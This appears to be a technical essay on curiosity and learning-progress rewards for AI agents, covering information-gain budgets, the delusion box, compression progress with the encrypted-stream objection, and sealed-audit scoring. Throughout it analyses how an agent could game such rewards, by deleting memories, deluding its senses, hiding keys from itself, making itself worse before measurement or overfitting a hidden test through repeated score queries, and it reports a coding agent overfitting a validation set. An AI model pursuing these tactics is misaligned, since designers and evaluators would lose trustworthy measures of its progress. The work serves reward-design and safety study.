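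In a separate test, the only randomness came from a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. After 200 steps, the KL agent had visited 99% of the reachable tiles, the Square agent 87% and the Shannon agent 73%. These agents had independent beliefs about each tile. When Aslanides instead gave them hypotheses that differed only in where the dispenser was, the KL agent averaged 77%. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so it valued every action at zero and moved at random.

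### A lifetime budget of information

The wandering agent had no information left to gain. An agent's total expected information gain can never exceed the entropy of its initial beliefs, however long it runs and whatever it does. This agent started with at most 100 hypotheses, one for each tile, so that entropy was at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

The proof starts with a single observation. Before the agent looks, the average of its possible new weights for any hypothesis equals the old weight, because Σ ξ(e) × w(ν)ν(e)/ξ(e) = w(ν). Writing out the KL divergence and using this fact gives

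expected KL(new beliefs‖old beliefs) = entropy of old beliefs − expected entropy of new beliefs

Adding this up over T observations cancels every entropy except the first and the last:

expected total gain = entropy of the prior − expected entropy after T observations

Entropy is never negative when the hypotheses form a list, so the total is at most the entropy of the prior. Choosing an action does not by itself change the agent's beliefs about the world, so the proof holds however the agent acts. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses the same bound to show that an agent explores only a limited amount.

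With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the budget is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If each question rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, the agent uses up the budget in ten questions. If the answers are right only three-quarters of the time, the first answer provides about 0.19 bits, so learning takes longer but the budget stays the same. By contrast, a Shannon agent watching the coin tile would collect 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps.

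The agent may never be able to use up the whole budget. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before then can rule it out, and after Tuesday the agent can replace the date with a later one.

The bound applies to the average under the agent's own beliefs, so the gains in a single life can add up to more than the bound. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) show in *Planning to Be Surprised* that this can happen when an unusual run of data pushes beliefs away from the prior and later data pull them back. Both moves count as positive gains, although the agent ends up close to where it began.

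Some priors have no finite budget. Sun and colleagues show that if an agent considers every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 equally likely, its expected gain grows like the logarithm of the number of flips. By direct calculation, the expected gain is 0.28 bits from the first flip, about 4.4 bits from the first thousand and about 9.4 bits from the first million. A KL agent would therefore watch an unfamiliar coin for a while, then less and less as other things became more informative.

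*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that considers every computable world, with a prior that favours simple ones just strongly enough to have finite entropy. The agent normally pursues an ordinary reward, but the more it expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to explore. Its learning budget is finite, so the probability of exploring falls to zero, and the researchers prove that its performance approaches the best possible. Running out of things to learn is useful in this design, but it would leave an agent that cares only about learning with nothing to do, which gives that agent a reason to forget.

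### Refilling the budget by forgetting

The proof assumes that beliefs change only by Bayes' rule. That holds if the agent always has its complete history, but a real machine's memory can fail. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau says that robots may suffer amnesia as people do, for instance after a collision, and that an agent would have trouble noticing changes to its memory.

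The effect on the budget is an inference from the proof. Suppose the agent with 1,024 hypotheses earns its 10 bits in ten questions and then resets its beliefs to the prior. It can ask the same questions again and earn another 10 bits. If each reset takes one step, the agent collects 910 bits in 1,000 steps. Erasing one answer at a time would earn only 505 bits, since after the first ten questions the agent would have to erase on every other step.

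The choice of formula matters if the score also covers the reset. Aslanides scores the fall in entropy, while Cohen and colleagues use the KL divergence between new and old beliefs. The two have the same average for honest learning. But the reset raises the entropy from 0 to 10 bits, so the entropy formula deducts 10 bits and cancels the agent's earlier gain. KL divergence is positive whenever beliefs change, so it rewards the agent for forgetting. That reward is infinite if the reset restores any hypothesis the agent had completely ruled out.

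If the entropy formula covers every change in belief, the total cannot exceed 10 bits, no matter how often the agent resets. But the agent could gain all 10 bits at once by becoming certain of an arbitrary hypothesis without evidence. If the score compares beliefs only just before and just after each observation, the agent can reset between observations without lowering its score under either formula.

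### The delusion box

An agent might change what reaches its senses instead of changing its memory. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program. The box runs the program on the real observation and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves the observation unchanged.

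Ring and Orseau argue that three common kinds of agent would use the box to cheat. A reinforcement learner would replace its reward with the maximum, 1, once it gave the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it could get without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. An agent with a goal would show itself whatever counts as success, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would show itself something predictable.

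They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent would not consistently use the delusion box. Their version of the agent tries to minimise ρ(h), the combined prior weight of all the deterministic worlds that fit its history h. The agent chose the box's program, so it knows the output. Every possible world that contains a delusion box would produce that same output, so seeing it rules out none of those worlds, and using the box can never push ρ(h) below their combined weight. The real world is only one of them and has a smaller weight, so the agent can lower ρ(h) further by observing it.

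For example, suppose the worlds with boxes have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰ and the real world has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. The agent can collect at most 20 bits of surprisal by looking only at the box's output, but close to 500 bits by exploring honestly.

Ring and Orseau present an argument, not a formal proof, about an agent that already knows its environment. They expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. Orseau gave MIRI a shorter version, saying that an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment because "it already knows what it would introduce". He conceded that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could call this self-delusion. The KL agent he later developed with Lattimore and Hutter does not have this weakness.

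Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They consider an agent that scores a point whenever its input differs from its prediction, and argue that the agent has to stay intelligent to be surprised. Their argument assumes that a modified agent receives only predictable inputs. In the 00010111 world, losing a bit of memory doesn't change the agent's inputs, but the agent is surprised by them far more often.

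### A box whose output the agent cannot foresee

Ring and Orseau do not require their agents to be computable. An agent with unlimited time knows a program's output as soon as it chooses the program, but a bounded agent can know every line of the code and still not know what it will output. Ring and Orseau do not analyse bounded agents, so the following calculations are an inference.

A bounded agent could surprise itself in several ways. It could load a program that takes more computation than the agent's predictor can use for each forecast, if the box is fast enough to run it. It could load a pseudorandom generator and then delete the seed from its memory. If the score comes from a separate predictor with no access to the program, the agent doesn't have to delete anything.

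Suppose each observation carries 8 bits and the box's output looks random to the predictor. A Shannon agent then expects 8 bits at every step. No source can provide more, since there are only 256 possible observations, so the agent never has a reason to switch the box off. After 63 steps it has collected 504 bits, so by its own estimate ρ(h) is below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the weight of the real world in the example above. According to Ring and Orseau's argument, however, the box alone could never bring ρ(h) below 2⁻²⁰.

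The table shows what different agents would expect to earn from a million bits of output from a generator with a 128-bit seed.

| Predictor | Shannon reward | KL reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time, knows the seed | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Unlimited time, seed erased | At most 128 bits | At most 128 bits |
| Bounded, treats the output as coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | 0 bits |
| Bounded, treats each bit as an unknown fact | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

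Orseau's claim holds when the predictor has unlimited time and has the seed. For a bounded KL agent, the result depends on how it models a calculation it cannot carry out. If it treats the output as coin tosses, its beliefs don't change and it gets no reward. If it treats each bit as a fixed fact it doesn't know yet, it gains one bit of information from each bit it sees. Both models predict the data equally well, so accuracy gives the agent no reason to prefer the model that yields no reward.

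A designer could require the agent to treat unpredictable output as coin tosses, but the agent could then load easy puzzles instead of noise. For example, a program could choose a ten-bit pattern through a calculation too long for the predictor to run, then repeat the pattern several times. A predictor that considers repeating patterns would soon recognise it and gain about 10 bits, and the agent could then load a program that picks another pattern. The budget does not prevent this if the agent can keep making new patterns, because beliefs that treat each pattern as a separate unknown have no finite entropy. The agent would learn something each time, but only about patterns it had arranged for itself.

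## Compression progress and the encrypted stream

An agent rewarded for compression progress can also profit from puzzles that it sets itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gives the fullest account of this reward in *Driven by Compression Progress*. His agent stores everything it has done and sensed, and a compressor, such as a neural network, keeps looking for shorter ways to encode that history. When the compressor improves, the agent earns the number of bits saved:

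reward at step t+1 = C(pₜ, hₜ₊₁) − C(pₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁)

Here hₜ₊₁ is the history up to step t+1, pₜ and pₜ₊₁ are the compressor before and after the improvement, and C is the number of bits needed to encode the history with a given compressor. Both terms use the same history. If the first term used the shorter history hₜ, each new observation would reduce the reward just by adding something to encode.

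The simplest choice for C is the length of the program that reproduces the history. Schmidhuber also suggests adding the logarithm of the program's running time, so that saving one bit is worth as much as halving the time. (Levin complexity, Kt, is the lowest value this sum can take.)

Schmidhuber wanted the formula to explain a great deal of human behaviour. He calls data beautiful to an observer who can encode it in few bits, and interesting while that number is still falling. Newton's law of gravity takes a few symbols to write, but it shortens the description of every falling apple. People learn nothing more from a song they have just heard ten times in a row, and one with a strange rhythm and unfamiliar harmonies may sound like noise, so they choose songs in between. A joke puts familiar ideas together in a way that suddenly makes them simpler to describe. Schmidhuber argues that the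 same drive moves infants, mathematicians and comedians, and he recommends building it into machines that rarely receive external rewards.

Like Hou and colleagues' reward for learning progress, the formula gives essentially no reward for pure noise, which no compressor can shorten. It gives none for pure repetition either, because the compressor of an agent sitting in the dark soon predicts the darkness perfectly and cannot improve.

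Adding up the rewards over a lifetime shows which data would pay best. This step is an inference from the formula. Each new observation raises the cost of the history by some amount when it arrives, and each reward equals a reduction in that cost. If the initial compressor's own length is left aside, then

total reward = sum of all arrival costs − cost of the whole history at the end

The agent therefore does best with data that take many bits to encode when they arrive and few later. Static always takes many bits and darkness takes few almost from the start, so neither earns much reward. The total reward can never exceed the raw length of the data, as long as the compressor can fall back on storing an observation bit by bit.

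### Yudkowsky's objection

At the Singularity Summit in New York in 2009, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as a goal for advanced AI. Yudkowsky objected during the questions, as he recounts in *AI Alignment*, MIRI's transcript of his 2016 Stanford talk. He agreed that science helps an agent compress what it observes, but said the agent would score far higher by building a device that encrypts a regular stream of bits and later reveals the key.

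For example, the device could start with one megabyte of ones (8,388,608 bits). It picks a random 256-bit key, uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch the key to the same length, and flips each bit where the generator outputs 1. The result looks like coin tosses to the agent, so its compressor has to store every bit. Then the device displays the key. The agent can now rerun the generator and undo the flips to recover the ones, so its encoding of the stream shrinks to the key and a short program.

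This saves 8,388,352 bits, minus a few thousand for the program. By the sum above, the reward for a stream of this length cannot exceed 8,388,608 bits, so the device gets over 99.9% of the maximum. It can then pick a new key and start again. The original stream has to be regular, because a stream of coin tosses would still be incompressible after decryption.

Soares (2015) puts the objection in writing in *The Value Learning Problem*, quoting an earlier statement of the goal from *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007). The goal is to create observations with a regularity that is "previously unknown / unpredictable but quickly learnable". An encrypted stream fits this description well because the agent cannot predict it without the key but can learn its pattern at once with the key. Soares expects an agent with this goal to acquire resources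 and build devices that produce such streams, and thinks it much less likely to do anything resembling human creative work.

Yudkowsky calls this an unforeseen maximum. Schmidhuber thought of activities that score well and that people value, such as science and art, but not of the one that scores highest. Yudkowsky adds that a capable AI searches through more plans than its designers can, or at least different ones, so they cannot rely on having imagined the highest-scoring plan.

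The objection is about what maximises the formula, and it applies only to an agent that can build or find such a device. The maze-exploring and Atari-playing agents in Hou and colleagues' tests could do neither, so their good results with noise are not evidence against the objection.

### Rayhawk's version and its arithmetic

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) reports and analyses a similar objection that Steve Rayhawk made in 2009. In Rayhawk's version, the agent watches the output of a pseudorandom generator with an unknown seed, rather than an encrypted message, and then looks up the seed. The compression saving is the same as in Yudkowsky's version, because encrypting a stream of ones produces the generator's output with every bit flipped.

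Looks points out that the reward depends on how the agent scores programs and which ones it can find. Suppose again that the seed has 256 bits and the output has 8,388,608 (2²³) bits. Three cases give very different results.

The first observer cannot search through all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, because even a machine that tried a billion billion per second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years. The observer therefore has to store the whole output until it learns the seed.

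The second observer can use any program, however slow, and counts only program length. It can compress the stream without being told the seed, by storing roughly the first 256 bits of the output and a program that tries every seed until one reproduces those bits, then prints the rest. Learning the seed would barely shorten this description, because the seed is also 256 bits long.

The third observer can also use any program but adds the base-2 logarithm of the program's running time to the description length. If generating a bit takes one step, testing 2²⁵⁶ seeds against 256 bits each takes 2²⁶⁴ steps, which adds 264 bits. Once the observer has the seed, its program only has to print 2²³ bits, which adds 23 bits.

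| Observer | Cost before learning the seed | Cost after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot search seeds, counts length | 8,388,608 | 256 | 8,388,352 |
| Can use any program, counts length | about 256 | 256 | about 0 |
| Can use any program, counts length + log₂ time | 256 + 264 = 520 | 256 + 23 = 279 | 241 |

These figures exclude the programs' code. Adding running time makes no difference for the first observer, because copying the stream and generating it each take about 2²³ steps.

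Looks gives a much smaller gain for the third case, about log n for a seed of n bits. That would be 8 bits here instead of 241. The difference comes from the length of the stream. In Looks's version, an n-bit seed produces 2ⁿ bits of output. Even a program that has the seed then needs 2ⁿ steps to print the stream, and searching all the seeds takes only about n times as long. For a stream of L bits, the gain is roughly

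n + log₂ n − log₂ L

When L = 2ⁿ, this is log₂ n, as Looks found. Looks puts the totals at about n + log n before the seed is known and n after. Both should be larger by n, since the programs have to store n bits and also run for at least 2ⁿ steps, but this doesn't affect the difference between them. When the stream is much shorter than 2ⁿ bits, the gain is close to n.

Looks's choice of length also weakens the objection he was analysing. At that ratio, a stream of 8,388,608 bits would have a seed of only 23 bits. An ordinary computer could try all 8,388,608 seeds, so the agent could compress the stream without help. A 256-bit seed would need a stream of about 10⁷⁷ bits, which no machine could store. Rayhawk's objection works best with a long seed and a stream of moderate length, as in the table.

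### Why the observer has to be bounded

The stream's Kolmogorov complexity is low both before and after the key is revealed. Revealing the key changes only the shortest encoding that the agent can find, so an agent with unlimited time would gain little from the key. Looks accepts that this does not rescue the proposal, because Schmidhuber designed it for agents with limited computing power.

A bounded agent could write down the search program, though it could never finish running it. If the agent built the device, it could also prove that the search would succeed, and it could count this short program as its encoding before the device reveals the key. Learning the key would then shorten the encoding by almost nothing, if only program length counted. Schmidhuber's procedure does not allow the agent to count an unrun program, since it scores a compressor by running it on the stored history.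 A designer could change the procedure to accept proofs, but that would help only if the agent knew how the device worked, and an agent could avoid finding out.

To exploit the encrypted stream, the agent has to handicap itself by hiding the key from its own compressor. Schmidhuber's agent stores its actions as well as its observations, so if it chooses the key, the key is already in its history and its compressor can use it from the first bit. The stream then takes few bits to encode when it arrives, and the agent gains almost nothing from it. The agent could hide the key by deleting the record of its choice, but this would break Schmidhuber's rule that an agent should never throw data away. Or it could let a sealed device draw the key at random, as in Soares's version, and choose not to look inside.

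In both cases, the agent's compressor performs worse than it could have, and the agent earns its reward by restoring the lost performance. Deleting the record is plainly self-handicapping. The sealed device is harder to forbid, because good experiments sometimes depend on ignorance that the experimenter could have avoided. Doctors running a blinded drug trial, for example, arrange not to learn until the end which patients received the drug. But an agent that comes across a stranger's device and waits for the key has not made its compressor any worse.

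If the agent can modify its compressor directly, it does not need a device. Suppose it has learned the repeating cycle 00010111, has already seen 1,000 bits of it, and then gives up its third bit of memory. The old history now takes about 1,000 bits to encode instead of a few, so the agent loses about 1,000 bits of reward. Another 1,000 bits arrive, and each takes 1 bit to encode. When the agent restores its memory, all 2,000 bits can be encoded in a few bits again, so it collects about 2,000 bits of reward, for a net gain of about 1,000 bits without having learned anything new.

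In this example, the formula deducted the full loss of compression caused by forgetting, but only for the history that existed at the time. The later reward for relearning exceeded this deduction because it covered a history twice as long. An agent that forgot and relearned without receiving new data would gain no net reward.

### Replies to the objection

As a remedy, Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data. An agent would get no reward for progress on a pseudorandom sequence but some reward for progress on books or pictures of human faces. He thinks people's curiosity already works this way, and that even music and mathematics interest them because of links to bodily experience. He admits that the weighted principle is less elegant than the original but suggests it may be more practical.

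The weights would have to apply either to the data as they arrive or to what the agent finds in them, and both choices cause problems. If they apply to what the agent finds, the device could encrypt a photograph of a face that the agent has seen before. Once the agent has the key, it can replace the whole encrypted file with a reference to the earlier photograph and earn the full reward for progress on a face. If the weights apply to the data as they arrive, encrypted photographs would earn nothing, but neither would real discoveries in data that first look like noise. The digits of π, for instance, look random to simple statistical methods, so the agent would earn nothing for finding the short program that prints them.

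Soares gives a general reason to doubt such repairs. If a designer forbids one way of getting a high score, the agent will look for the nearest way that is still allowed. Here it could switch from an encrypted stream of ones to an encrypted photograph, which is a small change. The weights also require a designer to decide in advance which data matter, and the original formula was attractive partly because nobody had to.

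Looks offers another explanation for why human tastes differ from the formula, based on how people discount the future. Experiments suggest that people value a reward r after a delay t at roughly r/(1 + t). If t is in days, a person would prefer 10 units of reward in twelve days to 6 units in ten days, since 10/13 is more than 6/11. Ten days later, the same person would take the 6 units at once, because the 10 units, still two days away, are worth only 10/3. Looks argues that people who discount in this way spoil their pleasures by taking them too quickly, and so prefer experiences that limit how fast they can enjoy them.

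An encrypted stream yields its entire reward when the key appears, so this theory might partly explain why people find it unappealing. Looks does not make that connection himself. In any case, the theory concerns people's impatience and would not protect an artificial agent that valued the future consistently.

Schmidhuber does not seem to have published a direct reply, although Looks thanks him for discussing the paper. But some passages in *Driven by Compression Progress* suggest how he might answer. Herrmann and Schmidhuber still define interestingness through future compression progress.

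The agent is supposed to get bored with data that seem likely to remain incompressible, or that would take more effort to compress than other data. This gives it a good reason to ignore other people's encrypted messages, whose keys it will probably never see. But that reason doesn't apply to a device that reliably reveals its keys, which may be the easiest source of compression progress available.

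Schmidhuber also intends curiosity to support other goals. His controller pursues interesting data mainly when there is no external reward or no known way to get more. An agent that strictly followed this order of priority would run the device only at those times, though it might still take resources that people needed. Schmidhuber's formal version is less strict because it lets a designer add the two rewards together. A task worth 1,000 points would then compete with a device that yields a reward of more than eight million bits per round.

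The compression progress approach assumes that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future. Newton's law fits this assumption because it shortens the record of past falling apples and also predicts the next one. The encryption device violates it. After a thousand rounds, the agent can encode everything the device has shown it with a short program and a thousand keys, which total 256,000 bits. But each key was drawn independently, so the agent is no better at predicting the next stream than it was in the first round.

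## Scoring improvement against a fixed hidden test

Both tricks in the last section depend on the agent's history. With the encryption device, the agent adds new data of its choice to that history. Forgetting benefits the agent because the history grows before the agent relearns. Mittal and Gupta avoid this dependence by measuring progress on a sealed audit, a fixed distribution of test questions that is hidden from the agent and outside its control. The agent can still train on any data.

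Let E(θ) be the audit loss, meaning the average surprisal of the audit's answers under the agent's model θ. After each training step the agent receives

reward at step t = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ)

If the step makes the model worse, the reward is negative and counts against the agent. Over three steps, the rewards add up to

(E(θ₀) − E(θ₁)) + (E(θ₁) − E(θ₂)) + (E(θ₂) − E(θ₃)) = E(θ₀) − E(θ₃)

Each intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens over any number of steps, which mathematicians call telescoping:

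total reward = starting loss − final loss

Surprisal is never negative, so the total improvement can never exceed the starting loss. Mittal and Gupta verified this proof by computer. The encryption device would probably earn nothing, because it picks its keys after the audit is fixed, so learning a key doesn't help the agent answer any audit question.

### Forgetting and relearning

Suppose the audit asks for the next bit of the 00010111 cycle, given the three bits before it. An agent that uses all three has a loss of 0, and one that uses only two has a loss of 1 bit. The table compares the signed reward, a clipped reward that replaces negative values with zero, and the absolute change in loss for an agent that starts with two bits of memory and switches back and forth between two and three.

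| Step | Loss afterwards | Signed | Clipped | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns to use the third bit | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Forgets it | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Learns it again | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Forgets it again | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total after 1,000 steps | 1 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |

The audit stays the same size, unlike the history in Schmidhuber's formula, so the penalty for forgetting always equals the reward for relearning. When Mittal and Gupta made a model cycle between two states, its signed rewards added up to −0.07, exactly its change in audit loss, while its clipped rewards added up to 1.42.

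Designers of other rewards have made the same mistake. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto quote an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known bugs of this sort to rewards that are not differences in a potential, a fixed function that assigns a number to every state. The paper also proved that adding such a difference to an existing reward does not change the best policy. The signed audit reward is such a difference, and its potential is the audit loss times −1.

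The absolute change has been useful in practice. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) built a teacher program that picks practice tasks for a neural network and is rewarded with the change in the network's scores. They noted that these changes add up to the final score minus the initial one. But their teacher chose tasks by the absolute size of the change, so that it would also return to tasks the network was forgetting, and this improved almost every version they tried on adding decimal numbers. Their teachers followed simple rules, whereas one that planned ahead could deliberately let the network forget a task, then collect one reward for the fall in score and another for the recovery.

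Networks also forget without anyone planning it. Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, trained an agent on the Atari game *James Bond*, which always opens on the same screen. As the network learned about later parts of the game, it forgot the opening, so the RND reward for that screen kept rising when it should have fallen with every visit. With a clipped reward, such an agent would receive reward again each time it relearned the opening.

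### What a finite test can guarantee

Nobody can average over every possible question, so in practice the audit is a panel of n examples. Let Δ be the largest gap between panel loss and true loss for any model the agent could reach. Mittal and Gupta prove that

total panel reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

The total score depends only on the first and last models, because the losses in between cancel. At worst, the panel overstates the starting loss by Δ and understates the final loss by Δ, which overstates the total improvement by 2Δ regardless of the number of steps.

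If the agent can reach N different models and each loss lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

Δ ≤ R √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

Mittal and Gupta treat any forecast probability below 1% as 1%, so the loss on any answer is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With a million possible models, 512 examples and 95% confidence, 2Δ is at most about 1.2, and a panel 100 times larger reduces this to 0.12. But a neural network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^(32 million) possible states, and by the same formula, guaranteeing a Δ of 0.1 would take more than 23 billion examples. Sharper bounds exist for some kinds of model, but no bound helps if the agent can memorise the panel.

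If the audit includes noise, the agent can gain only a limited amount from it, because learning reduces the KL term of the loss but not the entropy. Suppose part of the audit is fair coin tosses and the agent starts out 99% sure of heads. Its average loss on the tosses is 3.33 bits, which it can reduce to 1 bit at best, so it gains at most 2.33 bits, once. An agent that starts with a forecast of 50% gains nothing from the tosses.

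### A comparison with curiosity rewards

Mittal and Gupta tested whether the reward helps a model learn, using programs that generate coloured-grid puzzles. In 24 families of puzzle, a hidden rule turned one grid into another. Another eight families were pure noise. At each of 5,000 steps, a scheduler chose which family to train on, favouring those that had brought higher rewards. Mittal and Gupta kept the scheduler the same and varied the reward, doing 20 runs with each version.

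One alternative was the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards the agent for errors in predicting features of the world that help it infer its own actions. The table also includes three schedules that ignored rewards.

| Reward or schedule | Accuracy on active grid cells | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Only learnable families | 39.1% | 0% |
| Signed audit progress | 38.7% | 21.9% |
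| Random choice of family | 37.6% | 25.0% |
| RND | 37.1% | 25.1% |
| Each family in turn | 37.1% | 25.0% |
| ICM | 34.7% | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 33.8% | 50.4% |

Prediction error led the scheduler to spend half its training on noise, as the noisy-TV problem would suggest. Audit progress gave the best accuracy of any reward, but it beat random choice by only about one percentage point and reduced time on noise by only about three. ICM spent less time on noise than audit progress but still learned less, so avoiding noise was not enough.

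Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) had also found random choice of tasks "a surprisingly strong benchmark" in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*. They compared several ways of measuring a fall in loss. The measurement is biased if it uses the example the network has just trained on, because the expected reward then equals true progress plus the variance of the gradient (the direction in which each example pushes the network). The scheduler therefore chooses the noisier of two tasks more often, even when progress on both is equal. Measuring the loss on a fresh example from the same task removes the bias.

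Graves and colleagues found that improvement on an example from the final target task varied a lot and made little sense as a score early in training, when the network could not yet improve on the target, even though such an example seems the most relevant. In ordinary training, the biased measure gave the most consistent results. This is a practical drawback of the sealed audit, since a test that is hard to game may also give a beginner little guidance. An audit with questions at every level of difficulty might reduce the problem.

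### Breaking the conditions

Mittal and Gupta also tested removing each of the proof's conditions. When they scored the model on data from its own training stream, it appeared to improve by 29 to 30, while its loss on the sealed audit fell by only 0.72 to 0.74. Scoring on the stream overstated the improvement by a factor of about 40. With the most heavily biased stream, the audit loss rose slightly. Rewards on a changing stream don't telescope, because each step measures the loss on different data.

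A model trained directly on a panel of 24 examples appeared to improve by 2.39 but did worse by 1.50 on fresh examples.

An agent can overfit a panel without seeing any of its questions. In another experiment, an attacker could propose changes to a model and see only the resulting scores. After the attacker had received 8,000 scores from a panel of 200 examples, the model's apparent improvement on the panel exceeded its improvement on fresh data by 3.24, about twice the limit of 2Δ = 1.64. The table shows how this gap depended on what the attacker could see.

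| What the attacker sees | Excess progress |
|---|---|
| Every score on the full panel | 3.24 |
| Scores on fresh subsamples | 1.37 |
| Scores released by the Ladder method | 0.00 |
| Rounded scores | 0.00 |
| One-shot release | 0.00 |

Larger panels also helped. With full scores, the attack exceeded the limit in all 20 runs when the panel had 800 examples or fewer, and in none when it had at least 3,200. However, the limit is lenient. The 1.37 units of false progress that count as a successful defence here are almost twice the real improvement in the test with the model's own stream.

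*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a scoring method designed for machine-learning competitions. The method releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.1 and a best loss of 2.0, models with losses of 1.95 and 3 would both receive a score of 2.0. An attacker therefore learns little from small chance improvements. The method's error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of that number. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* found that even the best scores alone can leak enough about the hidden data for an attack on regression problems, where the answers are numbers.

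 The attack in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) uses the released scores to decide which features a model should include.

The Ladder also changes the agent's reward, although Blum and Hardt did not design it as a reward. If the agent forgets something, the released score stays at its previous best, so the agent loses no reward. Relearning earns no reward either, because the agent has to beat its old record. The agent therefore still can't gain by repeatedly forgetting and relearning, but it could finish with a worse model than the one it was rewarded for, so a designer would have to keep the best-scoring version.

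Every reward reveals something about the audit to the agent, so every panel eventually has to be replaced. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) proves that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can validly answer about n² questions from n samples if each question may depend on earlier answers. The Ladder avoids this limit by estimating only the losses of models that set a new record. Rounding the reward also reveals less, but it would hide an honest agent's small improvements.

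AI agents that do research already overfit in this way. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a small set of tasks that would predict a model's score on a full benchmark. The agent saw only the validation error, which it cut from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on a model kept out of the search rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

Chance alone can look like steady progress. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) considers a system that adopts a proposed change whenever it gets a higher score. If all the proposals are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the i-th proposal sets a new record with probability 1/(i + 1). A run of 100 proposals would produce about four "improvements" on average, but the expected gain on an independent audit would be zero.

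### What a learner does with a capped reward

The telescoping proof shows that cycles yield no net reward, but a learning program may still learn to repeat them. Metoyer (2026) tested a reward with the same structure in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. An agent in a small grid world had three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. The needs grew over time, and the reward was the fall in the sum of their squares, so an episode's total reward could never exceed the sum's starting value of 0.75.

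The agent's task was to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 agents ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. When the needs grew even faster, agents that did this averaged a total of −0.94, although they could have earned at least 0.97 by solving the task on every layout Metoyer checked. In a second task, no agent kept up this behavior.

Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 agents learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. The agents collected 93% to 96% of the maximum from their needs, but less than half of the total they could have collected by also reaching the goal. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, all 20 agents in a further test learned the task.

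Searching for a better reward did not solve the problem. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) reports that an automated search found a reward that helped agents learn, but adding a free reset cut their average success during training from 83% to 14%. For a sealed audit, the equivalent of a reset would be a way to make the measured loss read zero. The agent would then receive its whole budget at once, so the guarantee depends on the audit staying sealed.

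### Raising the starting loss

An agent can also increase the total reward available to it without seeing the hidden test. This is an inference from the formula, which defines the reward as the starting loss minus the final loss. If the agent can make itself worse before the first measurement, it can gain extra reward by recovering.

In the 00010111 example, an honest beginner gives each bit a probability of 1/2 and earns 1 bit by learning the cycle. An agent that already knows the cycle could earn more by first making confident wrong forecasts. With Mittal and Gupta's 1% floor on probabilities, it would start with a loss of 6.6 bits and earn all 6.6 by switching back to correct forecasts. Without the floor, it could earn an unlimited amount this way.

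The sabotage might be hard to see. Mittal and Gupta changed a model's loss by rescaling its confidence, without changing any of its answers. An agent could change one number to make itself overconfident, then change it back once scoring began.

Starting the measurements before the agent has learned anything would prevent this. A designer could also replace the measured starting loss with a constant, such as the loss of random guessing. Matiisen and colleagues' formula in effect does this, since it totals only the final scores. If scoring is split into periods, each period's starting loss should be the previous period's final loss. Otherwise the agent could forget material between periods and be rewarded again for relearning it. Adding new topics to the audit brings the problem back, because the agent could neglect or unlearn a topic before its first test.

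### Who chooses the questions

If the starting loss is fixed, the agent can affect only the final loss, so its goal becomes doing well on one particular test. Once it has learned everything on that test, it can't improve its score any further, however much remains to be discovered elsewhere.

Whoever writes the audit therefore decides what the agent is rewarded for learning. A physics audit written in 1850 would have had no questions about radioactivity, so an agent would have earned nothing for discovering it unless the discovery improved its other answers. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't show that an audit covers everything its users care about. Schmidhuber's formula could reward an agent for finding a regularity that nobody had thought to ask about. A fixed audit gives up that ability in exchange for protection against forgetting.

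## Pseudorandomness: unpredictable to every efficient observer

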